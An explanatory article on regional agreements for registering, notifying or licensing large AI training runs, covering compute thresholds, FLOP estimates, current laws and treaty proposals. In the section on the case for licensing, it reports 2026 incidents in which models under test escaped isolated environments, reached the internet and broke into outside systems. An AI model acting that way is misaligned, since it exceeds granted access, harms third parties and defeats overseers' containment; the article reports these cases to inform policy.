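# Regional agreements for licensing or registering large AI training runs

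## Training runs, compute thresholds and groups of states

In a regional agreement on large AI training runs, a limited group of states requires developers of very large AI models to register a training run, notify an authority of it, or obtain a licence for it. The states may be neighbours, such as the members of the European Union, or far apart. Unlike a worldwide treaty, such an agreement can begin while most of the world stays outside it. As of October 2026, no known regional agreement requires a licence for a training run. The European Union comes closest, with a duty to notify that is based on the amount of computation used to train a model. Several other governments have written laws that use the same measure.

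A training run is all the computation that sets a model's parameters from data, through to the finished model. The parameters are numbers inside the model, which the training software adjusts step by step until the model predicts its data well. For a language model, the data consist of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The longest stage, pre-training, gives the model general knowledge from a broad body of text. Shorter stages, together called post-training, then improve its ability to follow instructions or reason through problems. Each use of the finished model requires further computation, called inference.

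Regulators measure a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. FLOP is easily confused with FLOP/s, which measures a chip's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens the total number of operations to the distance a car has travelled.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, sets out the case for counting the operations used in training. A developer can estimate the number before training starts, and outsiders can check it from hardware use without seeing the model's design. Because computation is expensive, a high threshold also leaves out universities and small firms. The number of operations also correlates with capability. In data on 231 language models, those trained with more operations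 made smaller errors in predicting text.

Training compute helps to forecast a model's average performance across many tasks, but it does not reliably predict performance on any one of them. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and scores then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to scoring methods that give no credit for near misses. Whether or not they are right, a regulator who knows only the FLOP figure can expect a larger training run to produce a more capable model, but cannot tell what that model will be able to do.

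### Estimating the size of a run

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways to estimate the total. One starts from the design of the model. For the usual kind of large language model,

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where C is the training computation in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The factor of six comes from the two halves of a training step. In the forward pass the model makes its prediction, at a cost of about two operations per parameter for each token. In the backward pass the software works out how to correct the parameters, which costs about twice as much. Some models, known as mixture-of-experts models, switch on only part of their parameters for each token, and for those P covers the active parameters alone.

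Take a model with 300 billion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data:

6 × (3 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

The other method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s and U the share of that peak which the chips actually achieve. Suppose the developer of the example model has 16,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s each and keeps them at 40% utilisation. The cluster then performs 6.4 × 10^18 operations a second. It needs about 4.2 million seconds, or 49 days, to complete the run, and it passes 10^25 FLOP after about 18 days.

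These figures are realistic. According to Erben and colleagues, Nvidia's H100 chip peaks near 10^15 FLOP/s in the common 16-bit number format, utilisation is usually between 20% and 60%, and Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,384 H100s. Utilisation affects how long a run takes but not the total compute it uses. The example run would last 98 days at 20% utilisation and 33 days at 60%.

The two methods rarely agree this closely. Across 23 pairs of estimates, Erben and colleagues found that the hardware and parameter figures differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They propose that developers report both figures and use the geometric mean as the official one, and that a large gap prompt a closer look. Under the European Commission's lighter rule (2025), a provider may use any method if, in its best judgement, the estimate is accurate to within 30%, but it must document its assumptions.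 That margin does not affect the result in the example, since 30% less than 2.7 × 10^25 is still well above 10^25. If a provider reports 8 × 10^24, however, the true figure could be above or below the threshold.

Deciding which computation to count is harder. The EU rule uses cumulative computation, which the Commission interprets as all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best ten, the computation used to generate all 100 counts. The total excludes failed experiments, safety tests and, in distillation, the training of the larger "parent" model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one.

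Whether a compute count includes generating training data can affect the total more than anything else. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that learned by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and about 10^11 FLOP to learn from it, so counting only the learning would miss more than 99% of the computation. Language models now also learn partly from material they generate during training, so the simple formula for training compute fits them less well than it once did.

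### Thresholds in force

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. As of October 2026, such thresholds are in force in the European Union, in California and, by most accounts, in South Korea. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The EU's threshold is the lowest, at 10^25 FLOP. The AI Act presumes that a model above it has capabilities matching those of the most advanced models, and so classes it as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. These duties have applied since August 2025. An amending regulation of July 2026 postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, but according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* it did not roll back any rules already in force. The European Commission's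 *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) also gives a much lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, which helps to decide whether a model is general-purpose.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026 and sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Developers whose training runs exceed the threshold must publish a transparency report when they release a model and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks.

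New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses the same 10^26 figure and the same revenue test, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It shortens the incident reporting period to 72 hours. The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also covers a developer who has only begun a run and intends to pass the threshold, and it counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the compute total. A further provision, *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating such a model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement identifies the company, its owners and its contacts but does not describe any particular run.

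South Korea's position is less clear. Its AI Basic Act and Enforcement Decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the law firm Shin & Kim. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) reports that the science ministry's notice on the decree set the compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP. According to ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a system must also use state-of-the-art technology and meet the remaining criteria before the safety and incident-response duties apply. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, lists a potential broad impact on fundamental rights among those criteria.

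Unlike these accounts, Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* describes a final decree that omits the draft's safety provisions. The government had also promised to suspend fines temporarily, as Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*. It would be unwise to treat the Korean threshold as equal in force to the European one.

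The US government was the first to adopt a compute threshold. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than a set amount of computation, and President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025.

The example run, at 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, is above the EU threshold and below all the others. The same cluster would need 181 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, but large runs usually last two to four months, so a developer would rather buy more chips. Compute totals are also not strictly comparable across jurisdictions, because New York explicitly includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, while the EU count extends to private synthetic data. States that adopt the same threshold but different counting rules may disagree about which runs exceed it.

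### What the count misses

The main weakness of a compute threshold is that the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling, partly because algorithms improve. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research estimating that better algorithms contribute as much as doubling the training budget every nine months. If that pace held, a developer could match the example model with less than 10^25 FLOP after about 13 months, and the new model would fall outside the presumption that covered the old one. The estimate averages past progress, so 13 months is only an order-of-magnitude figure.

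Post-training is another cause. Erben and colleagues describe a model of 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a school mathematics test rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that used about 2% as much computation as the original training. The Chinese company DeepSeek put roughly 20% of the budget for its R1 model into post-training, mostly to improve reasoning. A cumulative count of FLOP includes post-training, but a modest increase in the count may accompany a large increase in capability.

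The compute count excludes inference after release. Models such as OpenAI's o1 perform better when they use more computation on each answer, so two models with the same training total can perform very differently in use. The EU guidelines also leave a gap for distillation, because a small model can acquire much of what a large one learned without the large model's training compute being added to its total. Erben and colleagues warn that any fixed definition gives developers a reason to favour designs that satisfy its wording but defeat its purpose.

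Defenders of thresholds reply that legislators can change them. The AI Act provides for updates, and Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year or keeping it at a tenth of the largest known run. They also show that updating is contentious, because more efficient algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while the limited number of models an authority can examine is a reason to raise it. The largest runs have been growing four- to fivefold a year, so a fixed threshold covers more models each year, even as more capable models become possible below it. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP, which would put the example run outside the presumption, and concentrating on the ten to twenty most advanced models.

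The other reply is to combine the compute count with tests of what a model can do. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* treats the threshold as a filter that selects models for closer scrutiny, and the AI Act lets the Commission designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact warrant it. The EU's combination extends coverage to more models, whereas South Korea's reduces coverage, because a large run there is excluded if it fails any of the other criteria.

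Pairing is the better approach for duties that apply to a finished model. It helps much less with duties that apply before training, because nobody can test a model that does not yet exist. An authority deciding whether a run may begin has little information beyond the planned computation and the developer's record. Compute therefore remains the most practical trigger for registering or licensing runs, despite its faults, which strengthens the case for updating the threshold regularly.

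### Reasons to act as a group

In a regional agreement, states commit to a common duty, either through shared institutions, as in the EU, or through parallel national laws. California, New York and South Korea use the same compute threshold but have no such agreement. Each legislature wrote its own law and can repeal it without breaking a promise to the others.

The strongest reason for such a commitment is that few people can examine a frontier model. If the target is ten to twenty models, it makes little sense for each of the EU's 27 members to build a separate team to study the same ones. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models, does the work once for all 27. Even so, the Commission acknowledges that outside model evaluation is still developing and that early methods may be inconsistent. Smaller states acting alone would have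 to draw on the same specialists.

A developer may withhold its model from a mid-sized country if the market there is not worth the cost of compliance. Withdrawing from a whole bloc costs far more, so an order to take a model off the market puts more pressure on the developer when it covers all the members.

A common rule also removes one motive for developers to move between member states. If one state required a licence for large runs and its neighbour did not, a developer could train in the neighbour and sell in both. Article 1 of the AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026), gives the functioning of the EU's internal market as a purpose of the law, and differing national thresholds would hinder it. It is uncertain how many developers would move, since the choice of site also depends on electricity, chips and staff. A common rule does not discourage moves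 out of the group unless it also covers models that developers train outside the group and sell inside it.

Finally, a group does not need to wait for the United States and China. The US federal reporting rule lasted less than fifteen months, and a worldwide treaty would need both governments to join and remain committed. A smaller group can start with willing states, test its forms and counting rules on real runs, and admit others later. However, it would have less visibility into clusters outside its territory, which may include many of the largest, and Erben and colleagues expect most methods of verifying training computation to require cooperation across borders.

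## Registration, notification and licensing

An agreement that sets a compute threshold must also specify whether developers of covered runs have to register them, notify an authority or obtain a licence. Public debate often blurs these duties. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a US law, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), developers of advanced systems would need federal approval before deploying them. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, described the bill as requiring a permit to work on such systems at all. The two accounts differ on whether a company could train a model before seeking approval.

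### What each duty requires

Under registration, a developer puts a training run on record and keeps the record current. Under notification, the developer tells an authority when a run has passed the threshold or is going to. Licensing makes training unlawful until an authority permits it. The developer acts first in all three cases, but the authority's powers differ, and so does what happens if it does not respond.

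| | Registration | Notification | Licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer files | Its identity, the place of training, the planned computation and a contact, with later updates | An estimate of the computation and the method behind it | An application covering expected capabilities, risks, security and test plans |
| When | Before the run, or within a fixed time of its start | By a deadline after the run passes the threshold, or after the developer learns that it will | Before training |
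| What the authority may refuse | An incomplete or false entry | Nothing, though it may ask for more information | The run itself |
| If the authority stays silent | Training may go on | Training may go on | Training may not begin |

A government can give a registration requirement some force without judging whether models are safe. New York bars large developers that have no disclosure statement on file, but it does not assess their models before accepting the statement. A legislature could similarly bar developers that have not registered their training runs.

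The clearest past case of notification is the US reporting rule of 2023. It required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP and disclose their cybersecurity and risk management practices (Rahman 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23 FLOP. The government could read the reports, but the rule did not require developers to get its approval.

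*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives the fullest description of the paperwork for licensing. Belfield suggests that a developer submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the run is acceptably safe. Operators of nuclear power plants already write safety cases. The run would go ahead only if the regulator was satisfied that the risks were low enough. Belfield presents licensing as the last step in a gradual process in which governments first ask for advance notice, then require a risk assessment, and only later require approval.

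Small changes in drafting can turn one duty into another. A notification law may require the developer to wait, say, 30 days after giving notice, and let the run begin if the authority does not object in that time. A licensing law may have the same effect if it treats an application as approved when the authority misses its deadline. A register becomes a licence in practice if officials accept an entry only after reviewing the run's risks. States negotiating a common rule should therefore agree on whether a run may begin when the authority has not responded before they agree on what to call the duty.

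### Certification, release approval and audit

An authority might certify that a developer has adequate security and competent staff, and the developer could then train many models under one certificate. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements or for ways of verifying them. Four included approval by an authority before training, and the only two that included licences for developers or users were among those four. This suggests that their drafters did not think a certificate could replace a decision on the individual run.

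Belfield calls the later approval of a finished model a release gate and treats it separately from approval of the training run. S. 2938, a 2025 US Senate bill, has a weaker gate. According to the text on Congress.wiki, the bill would bar anyone from deploying an advanced system unless its developer takes part in a federal evaluation programme, with a fine of at least $1 million for each day of violation. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* gives the bill's threshold as 10^26 FLOP. The threshold counts training computation, but the ban covers deployment, so a developer could finish the run before the ban applied.

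An audit checks a developer's practices against a standard. It may lead to a licence or a sanction, but it does not itself give permission. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, circulated a draft bill in October 2026 that relies on audits. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that outside evaluators would regularly review each large developer and its models and report any imminent risk to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours. The evaluators would register with the department, but developers would not register their training runs.

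The same draft contains a power to halt, which puts the burden on the government to persuade a court after it has found a problem, rather than on the developer to persuade an authority before it trains. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*, the department would have to ask a federal judge to stop a model, and could do so only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. No other federal body could suspend development. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* mentions a House bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would also let the government halt dangerous deployments.

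The state laws of California, New York and Illinois do none of this. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### The example run under each duty

The example run uses 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 chips over 49 days. If each duty applies from 10^25 FLOP, the run reaches the threshold after about 18 days.

Under registration, the developer files an entry before training starts, receives a number and begins. Halfway through, it decides to train on 20 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, which raises the total compute to 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP and extends the run to 65 days. The developer amends the entry and continues training.

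How much warning a notification rule gives the authority depends largely on when the notice period starts. If the developer has two weeks from the moment the run passes the threshold, the authority may hear of it on day 32, when 17 days of the original run remain. A better-tuned cluster at 60% utilisation passes the threshold on day 12 and finishes on day 33, so notice on day 26 leaves one week. A duty that starts when the developer knows the run will pass the threshold gives far more warning, since the developer can estimate the total compute before training.

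Under licensing, the developer applies before training. Suppose the authority has 60 days to decide. The developer can show it the design, the data, the cluster and the test plan, but there is no model to examine yet. The authority might grant the licence on condition that the developer isolates its test systems and hands over a checkpoint, a saved copy of the unfinished model, on day 18 of training. It could then test the checkpoint before letting the run continue. The extra five trillion tokens would require an amended licence, because the original covered only 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

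Planning errors also matter more under licensing than under notification. If a developer plans a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP and overshoots by 20%, it ends at 1.08 × 10^25, above a threshold of 10^25. Under a notification rule it would only have to inform the authority, but under a licensing rule it would have trained without permission and, unless it stopped in time, committed an offence. A careful legislature would require developers to apply for runs somewhat below the threshold, or allow a short grace period.

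### The case for licensing

The case for licensing training runs requires four claims to be true: serious harm can arise before a model is released, the harm cannot be undone, an authority can judge the risk in advance, and developers will not reliably stop on their own. If harm arose only after release, approving the finished model would be enough. If the harm were reversible, liability and incident reports might be enough. If nobody could judge the risk in advance, refusing permission would be arbitrary. If developers reliably stopped on their own, a duty to notify would give governments most of what they need.

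MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* recounts incidents from 2026 that bear on the claim about harm before release. In late July, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later acknowledged that the models had also accessed four other public services. Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments run by outside firms and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. A Meta model hacked another company after a misconfigured test gave it internet access.

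These cases show that a model can harm outsiders before its developer sells it, and approval at release would have come too late in all of them. They are weaker evidence for licensing the training run, because the models already existed and the failures happened in the set-up of tests. A licence granted months earlier would have helped only if it had included conditions on testing. Training can resemble testing, however. In reinforcement learning, a model acts, often with software tools, and the training process adjusts it according to the results. If those tools can reach the internet, the same kind of failure can happen during the run. On this evidence, the conditions attached to a licence matter more than whether it is granted.

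The claim of irreversibility has less direct support. Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed so far has caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The argument concerns future models. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, a Common Dreams opinion article of October 2026, makes the legal argument that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all depend on someone being able to pay for the harm afterwards, and nobody can pay for a catastrophe. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that avoiding the training of a dangerous model would be far cheaper than containing its capabilities later.

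Whether training is the irreversible step depends on whether the developer keeps control of the model. A developer can delete a model that sits only on its own servers, but it cannot recall one whose parameters it has published, that thieves have copied, or that has copied itself elsewhere. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company met the third of the five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, at which a company can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. If that is still roughly true, finishing a dangerous model carries a real risk of losing control of it. Strict security conditions would reduce that risk, and so remove part of the reason for refusing runs outright.

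The claim that an authority can judge the risk in advance is the weakest of the four. Even some of the strongest supporters of approval before training concede that nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before it is trained (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). They would prefer to limit capabilities, and they limit computation as a substitute. Tests of finished models are not reliable enough either. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. Small changes in a test's wording can alter the result, and no list of dangerous capabilities is complete.

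In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) is sceptical of proposals to evaluate internal models before companies use them to develop their successors. He asks who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model was safe enough. A licensing authority would have to answer both questions with even less information.

Scher and colleagues argue that uncertainty is a reason for caution, and that governments should set low limits because they cannot predict when models will become dangerous. Miotti and Wasil, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, would require developers to provide positive evidence of safety. Taken literally, that standard amounts to a ban, since no developer can now provide such evidence for a model it has not trained. The policy researcher Righetti, whom the same review discusses, instead looks for tests clear enough to persuade the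 public that a model is dangerous, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with its help. Such a trial needs a working model, so it could support a decision to pause a run or block a release, but not a decision about whether to start a run.

A better reply is to give the authority questions that are easier to answer. It can check whether the developer has isolated its test systems, protected the parameters from theft, and named a person with the power to stop the run. It can also divide the decision into stages, as in the licence for the example run, and examine checkpoints as they appear. This supports licensing as a way to impose conditions, but it does not justify an authority that claims to know which runs will produce dangerous models.

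The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders points to earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt or pause if their technology outran their safeguards, and alleges that none has taken meaningful steps to keep them. That allegation comes from the sponsor of a bill against these companies and is probably too sweeping. The argument for licensing doesn't depend on it, because a voluntary promise leaves the developer to decide whether the condition has arisen, how long to stop and when to resume. Competition makes each decision harder, since a company that stops alone loses ground to the others.

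Contracts with outside overseers would help somewhat. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes them as a start but acknowledges that a laboratory facing a costly halt could withdraw, restructure or move the work to a country beyond the contract's reach. The paper concludes that lasting oversight will need statutes with licensing, compulsory reporting and sanctions. But a laboratory could also avoid a statute by moving abroad, unless the states most attractive to developers have joined the regional agreement.

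Together, the four claims support a licensing system that lets most runs proceed under conditions on security and testing and allows the regulator to stop them at set points. They give less support to refusing a licence at the outset, unless the developer cannot meet those conditions.

### Objections to licensing

Critics say that licences protect established companies. A large developer can absorb the cost of an application more easily than a new one can. An authority that has little evidence about the model will also tend to rely on the applicant's record, which a newcomer lacks. Large companies may also shape the criteria. The News International notes that Anthropic's draft comes from a company that the bill would regulate.

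Belfield replies that only a handful of companies can afford such runs, once or twice a year each, and that compliance would be a small fraction of their total cost. This is persuasive at 10^26 FLOP, but much less so at the 10^22 FLOP from which Scher and colleagues would require approval. Sixteen H100 chips, worth about $500,000, can perform that much computation in about a week at full rated speed, and a small company or a university laboratory can own that many. A threshold high enough to exclude them removes most of the objection, and a revenue or spending test can exempt small firms above it, as in the framework on which Anthropic based its draft.

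Delay is a more serious drawback. At Scher and colleagues' price, the 16,000 chips in the example run would cost about $500 million, and a 60-day review would take longer than the run. During the review, the developer can use the chips to serve existing models or train smaller ones. Belfield also argues that companies already spend a long time planning and assessing such runs, so sharing the assessment with a government would add little. That holds if the review overlaps with the planning, but not if the authority has too few staff and applications queue. Any delay would also put a developer at a disadvantage to rivals that train outside the group without waiting.

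The most fundamental objection to licensing is that it gives the state control over research. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues shows how extensive that control could be. Developers would give officials all their training code and supervised access to all their data, and covered runs could use only techniques on an approved list. The treaty would also ban some research into better algorithms. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could misuse the monitoring of runs and the tracking of researchers. They argue that the present course is worse, because a private company that built a controllable superintelligence could give perhaps one to ten people unrivalled power. They suggest narrow powers, shared international control and transparency as safeguards.

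Their comparison will convince only readers who already expect superintelligence fairly soon. Defenders of a licence that covers security and testing can adopt the safeguards without relying on the comparison, because such a licence needs no list of permitted techniques. They can also point out that governments already interrupt AI services without a licensing law. According to The News International, Anthropic said that US export-control restrictions halted access to two of its models on 12 June 2026, and that it restored access on 1 July. A statute with published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal could leave officials with less discretion than they have now. But a statute could also give officials too much discretion. Wilkins reports that under the Sanders–Casar bill, the head of the new department would have complete authority to define which AI counts as advanced.

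### The case for a register

Calls for registration came before any compute threshold became law. In July 2023 Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly published *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* through the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists their piece among the early scholarly arguments for a training compute threshold.

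With a register, officials would know how many large runs were under way, who was responsible for each and whom to call after an incident. Belfield notes that without one, governments used to learn of new models when companies announced them or chose to give notice. A legislature that later wanted to cover the ten to twenty most advanced models could use the entries to set its threshold, and a licensing authority could begin with a list of likely applicants. A register does not require officials to predict what a model will do, so the objection that defeats an ambitious licensing scheme hardly applies to it.

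Another reason for a regional group to start with registration is that states that disagree about acceptable risk can still agree on what an entry should contain. A shared register would save developers from filing several times, and it would expose differences between national counting rules when two states recorded different totals for the same run.

However, registration alone would not prevent incidents like those of 2026, since every company involved could have had a complete and accurate entry. Secretive developers would not register, and Rahman warns that developers may be able to spread a large run over scattered hardware instead of using one visible cluster. Entries that gave the location of a cluster or the timing of a run would also interest thieves and rivals, so officials would have to keep part of the register confidential.

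Some opponents fear that registration leads to licensing, and Belfield's path from advance notice to approval gives that fear a basis. But each step requires a new decision by legislators, who could equally use evidence from the register to leave the rules alone. In states without the staff to judge applications, a register with penalties for false or missing entries is more useful than licensing, because officials would approve applications without reading them.

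Treaty drafters have proposed registers of hardware too. Under a proposal by Scher and colleagues, each state would have 120 days to list every cluster larger than 16 H100 chips or their equivalent, with locations, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. It would then update the list at least every 90 days. Officials could compare the list with the declared training runs and ask about any large cluster that has no declared run.

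### Thresholds and approval in treaty proposals

Several proposed treaties would require approval for training runs within a certain size range and ban larger ones. No state has adopted any of them. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States give the most detailed procedure. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison supplies the figures for three other proposals, all from 2025: *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre, and a proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues for a global compute regime.

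| Proposal | Approval or licence from | Ban above | Example run (2.7 × 10^25 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | Needs a licence |
| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | Needs a licence |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | No such band | 10^25 FLOP | Banned |

The example cluster would pass 10^22 FLOP after 26 minutes and 10^24 FLOP in under two days. Scher and colleagues deliberately chose thresholds this low. DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and between 50 and 100 existing models had already passed 10^24. The treaty could not remove models whose parameters were public, so it would forbid training them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

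*A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's proposal would also limit the speed of a cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits as 10^19 FLOP/s for *A Narrow Path* and 10^20 FLOP/s for Aguirre. The example cluster has a combined peak of 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP/s but achieves only 6.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s in use. If the limit in *A Narrow Path* refers to peak speed, the cluster would be illegal even though the run could qualify for a licence. To comply, the developer would have to use at most 10,000 of the cluster's chips and train for about 78 days.

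Under Article IV of the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, a state must report any training run above 10^22 FLOP to a central technical body before it begins. The report includes the code, the data and an estimate of the total computation. Inspectors from the United States and China, present at the site, must each approve the run in writing, so it cannot go ahead if either government fails to respond. Either may also refuse or demand changes. During training, the technical body can ask for checkpoints, and it can order a pause if it sees worrying capabilities or behaviour. The body may exempt activities it considers safe, such as work on medical technology or self-driving vehicles, unless one of the two governments objects.

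Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that focuses on oversight during development. Above a compute threshold, auditors would examine models, information security and company governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would supervise the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. This is closer to an audit with the power to halt development than to the two signatures of Article IV. The treaty depends on evaluations that the same review describes as immature, although auditors who can examine a partly trained model have more evidence than inspectors who must decide before training starts.

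Proposals differ widely on how much training compute should trigger regulation. Scholefield and colleagues found thresholds ranging from 10^21 FLOP, in a 2023 proposal by Miotti and Wasil, to 10^25, in one by the campaign group PauseAI. Miotti's later proposal starts licensing at 10^25, ten thousand times the 2023 figure. These numbers reflect how cautious the drafters are and which models existed when they wrote, and nobody has derived them from a measured point at which models become dangerous.

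Better algorithms would weaken these limits, as they do the thresholds already in force. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly gain. At that rate, after two years of negotiation, a run at their limit of 10^24 FLOP could match what a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP achieves today. Miotti and Wasil propose that member states review the threshold at least once a year. Scher and colleagues would let the head of the technical body change it immediately in an emergency, but after thirty days the change would need the agreement of both the United States and China. They would also restrict research into better algorithms so that the threshold stayed effective for longer. A regional group that did not want to restrict research would have to revise its thresholds more often.

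A regional group could adopt the reports, checkpoints and pause orders in these drafts, with its own inspectors in place of the American and Chinese ones, but it should expect to have little effect on the pace of AI development worldwide, which the drafts are meant to control. Scher and colleagues estimate that even a halt by the United States alone might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A group without either country would gain less, so it should judge a licence by how safely its members' developers train and test their models.

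## The legal forms an agreement can take

States that agree to require licensing or registration of large training runs must also choose a legal form for the agreement. The form determines when the requirement takes effect, how a member can leave, and how quickly the group can change a compute threshold such as 10^25 FLOP. Speed matters more here than in most international agreements because the compute used in the largest runs grows four- to fivefold a year.

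To compare the forms, suppose that five states, A to E, negotiate a single rule, "register any run above 10^25 FLOP". All five governments support it, and A, B, C and D ratify it, but E never does. E may hope to attract developers who dislike registers. Or perhaps nobody in E can afford such a run, and its parliament sees no reason to spend time on the subject. A UN scientific panel gave states in that position some encouragement in November 2026 when, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), it advised that countries can also benefit from AI by building narrower systems or adapting openly available models.

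The table gives typical terms for each form, from the most binding to the least. Drafters can vary them.

| Form | How states make it | When it takes effect | How a state leaves | Time needed to change the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty with full obligations | Governments sign, then each state ratifies | After a set number of ratifications | Notice of 3 to 12 months | One to several years |
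| Framework convention with protocols | States ratify the convention, then each protocol | Separately for each text | Notice, separately for each text | Years, unless the protocol allows a vote |
| Treaty with a technical annex | As for a full treaty | As for a full treaty | As for a full treaty | About 6 to 18 months |
| Mutual recognition agreement | Governments conclude it on the basis of their national rules | When the members confirm that they are ready | Notice, often six months | As long as the slowest national change |
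| Model law | An assembly or expert body adopts a text for parliaments to copy | In each state, when its parliament enacts it | Repeal of the national law | A new vote in each parliament |
| Memorandum between authorities | Heads of agencies sign | On signature or an agreed date | Short notice | Weeks or months, if national law leaves the number to the agencies |
| Political declaration | Leaders endorse it | At once, without legal effect | No procedure | Days or weeks, without legal effect |

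### Treaties with full obligations

A full treaty puts both the duty to license or register training runs and the numerical threshold that triggers it in the main text. Negotiators settle the wording, governments sign, and each state then ratifies, usually after a vote in parliament. A signature alone does not bind a state to the treaty's duties. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the general rules for treaties, a state that has signed only has to avoid defeating the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify.

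How much damage E can do depends on the treaty's entry-into-force clause. If the treaty needs five ratifications, E can block the register for everyone simply by not ratifying. With a threshold of four, the register starts in A, B, C and D, and E isn't bound by it. A group that expects a member to ratify late should therefore set the threshold below its full membership.

Even a low ratification threshold can take years to meet. The African Union adopted a convention on cybersecurity and personal data in Malabo in June 2014. It needed fifteen ratifications from more than fifty member states, and it took effect in June 2023. Five willing states could move faster, but a busy or divided legislature can easily add two years.

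Most modern treaties let a state withdraw by giving notice. If a treaty has no such clause, the Vienna Convention generally rules out withdrawal unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. In those cases, the state must give twelve months' notice. A long notice period makes it harder for developers to avoid the duty by delaying a training run. The example run of 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP takes 49 days, so if D gave twelve months' notice, any similar run that began there in the next ten months would still finish under the duty. With three months' notice, a developer could wait until the withdrawal took effect before starting the run.

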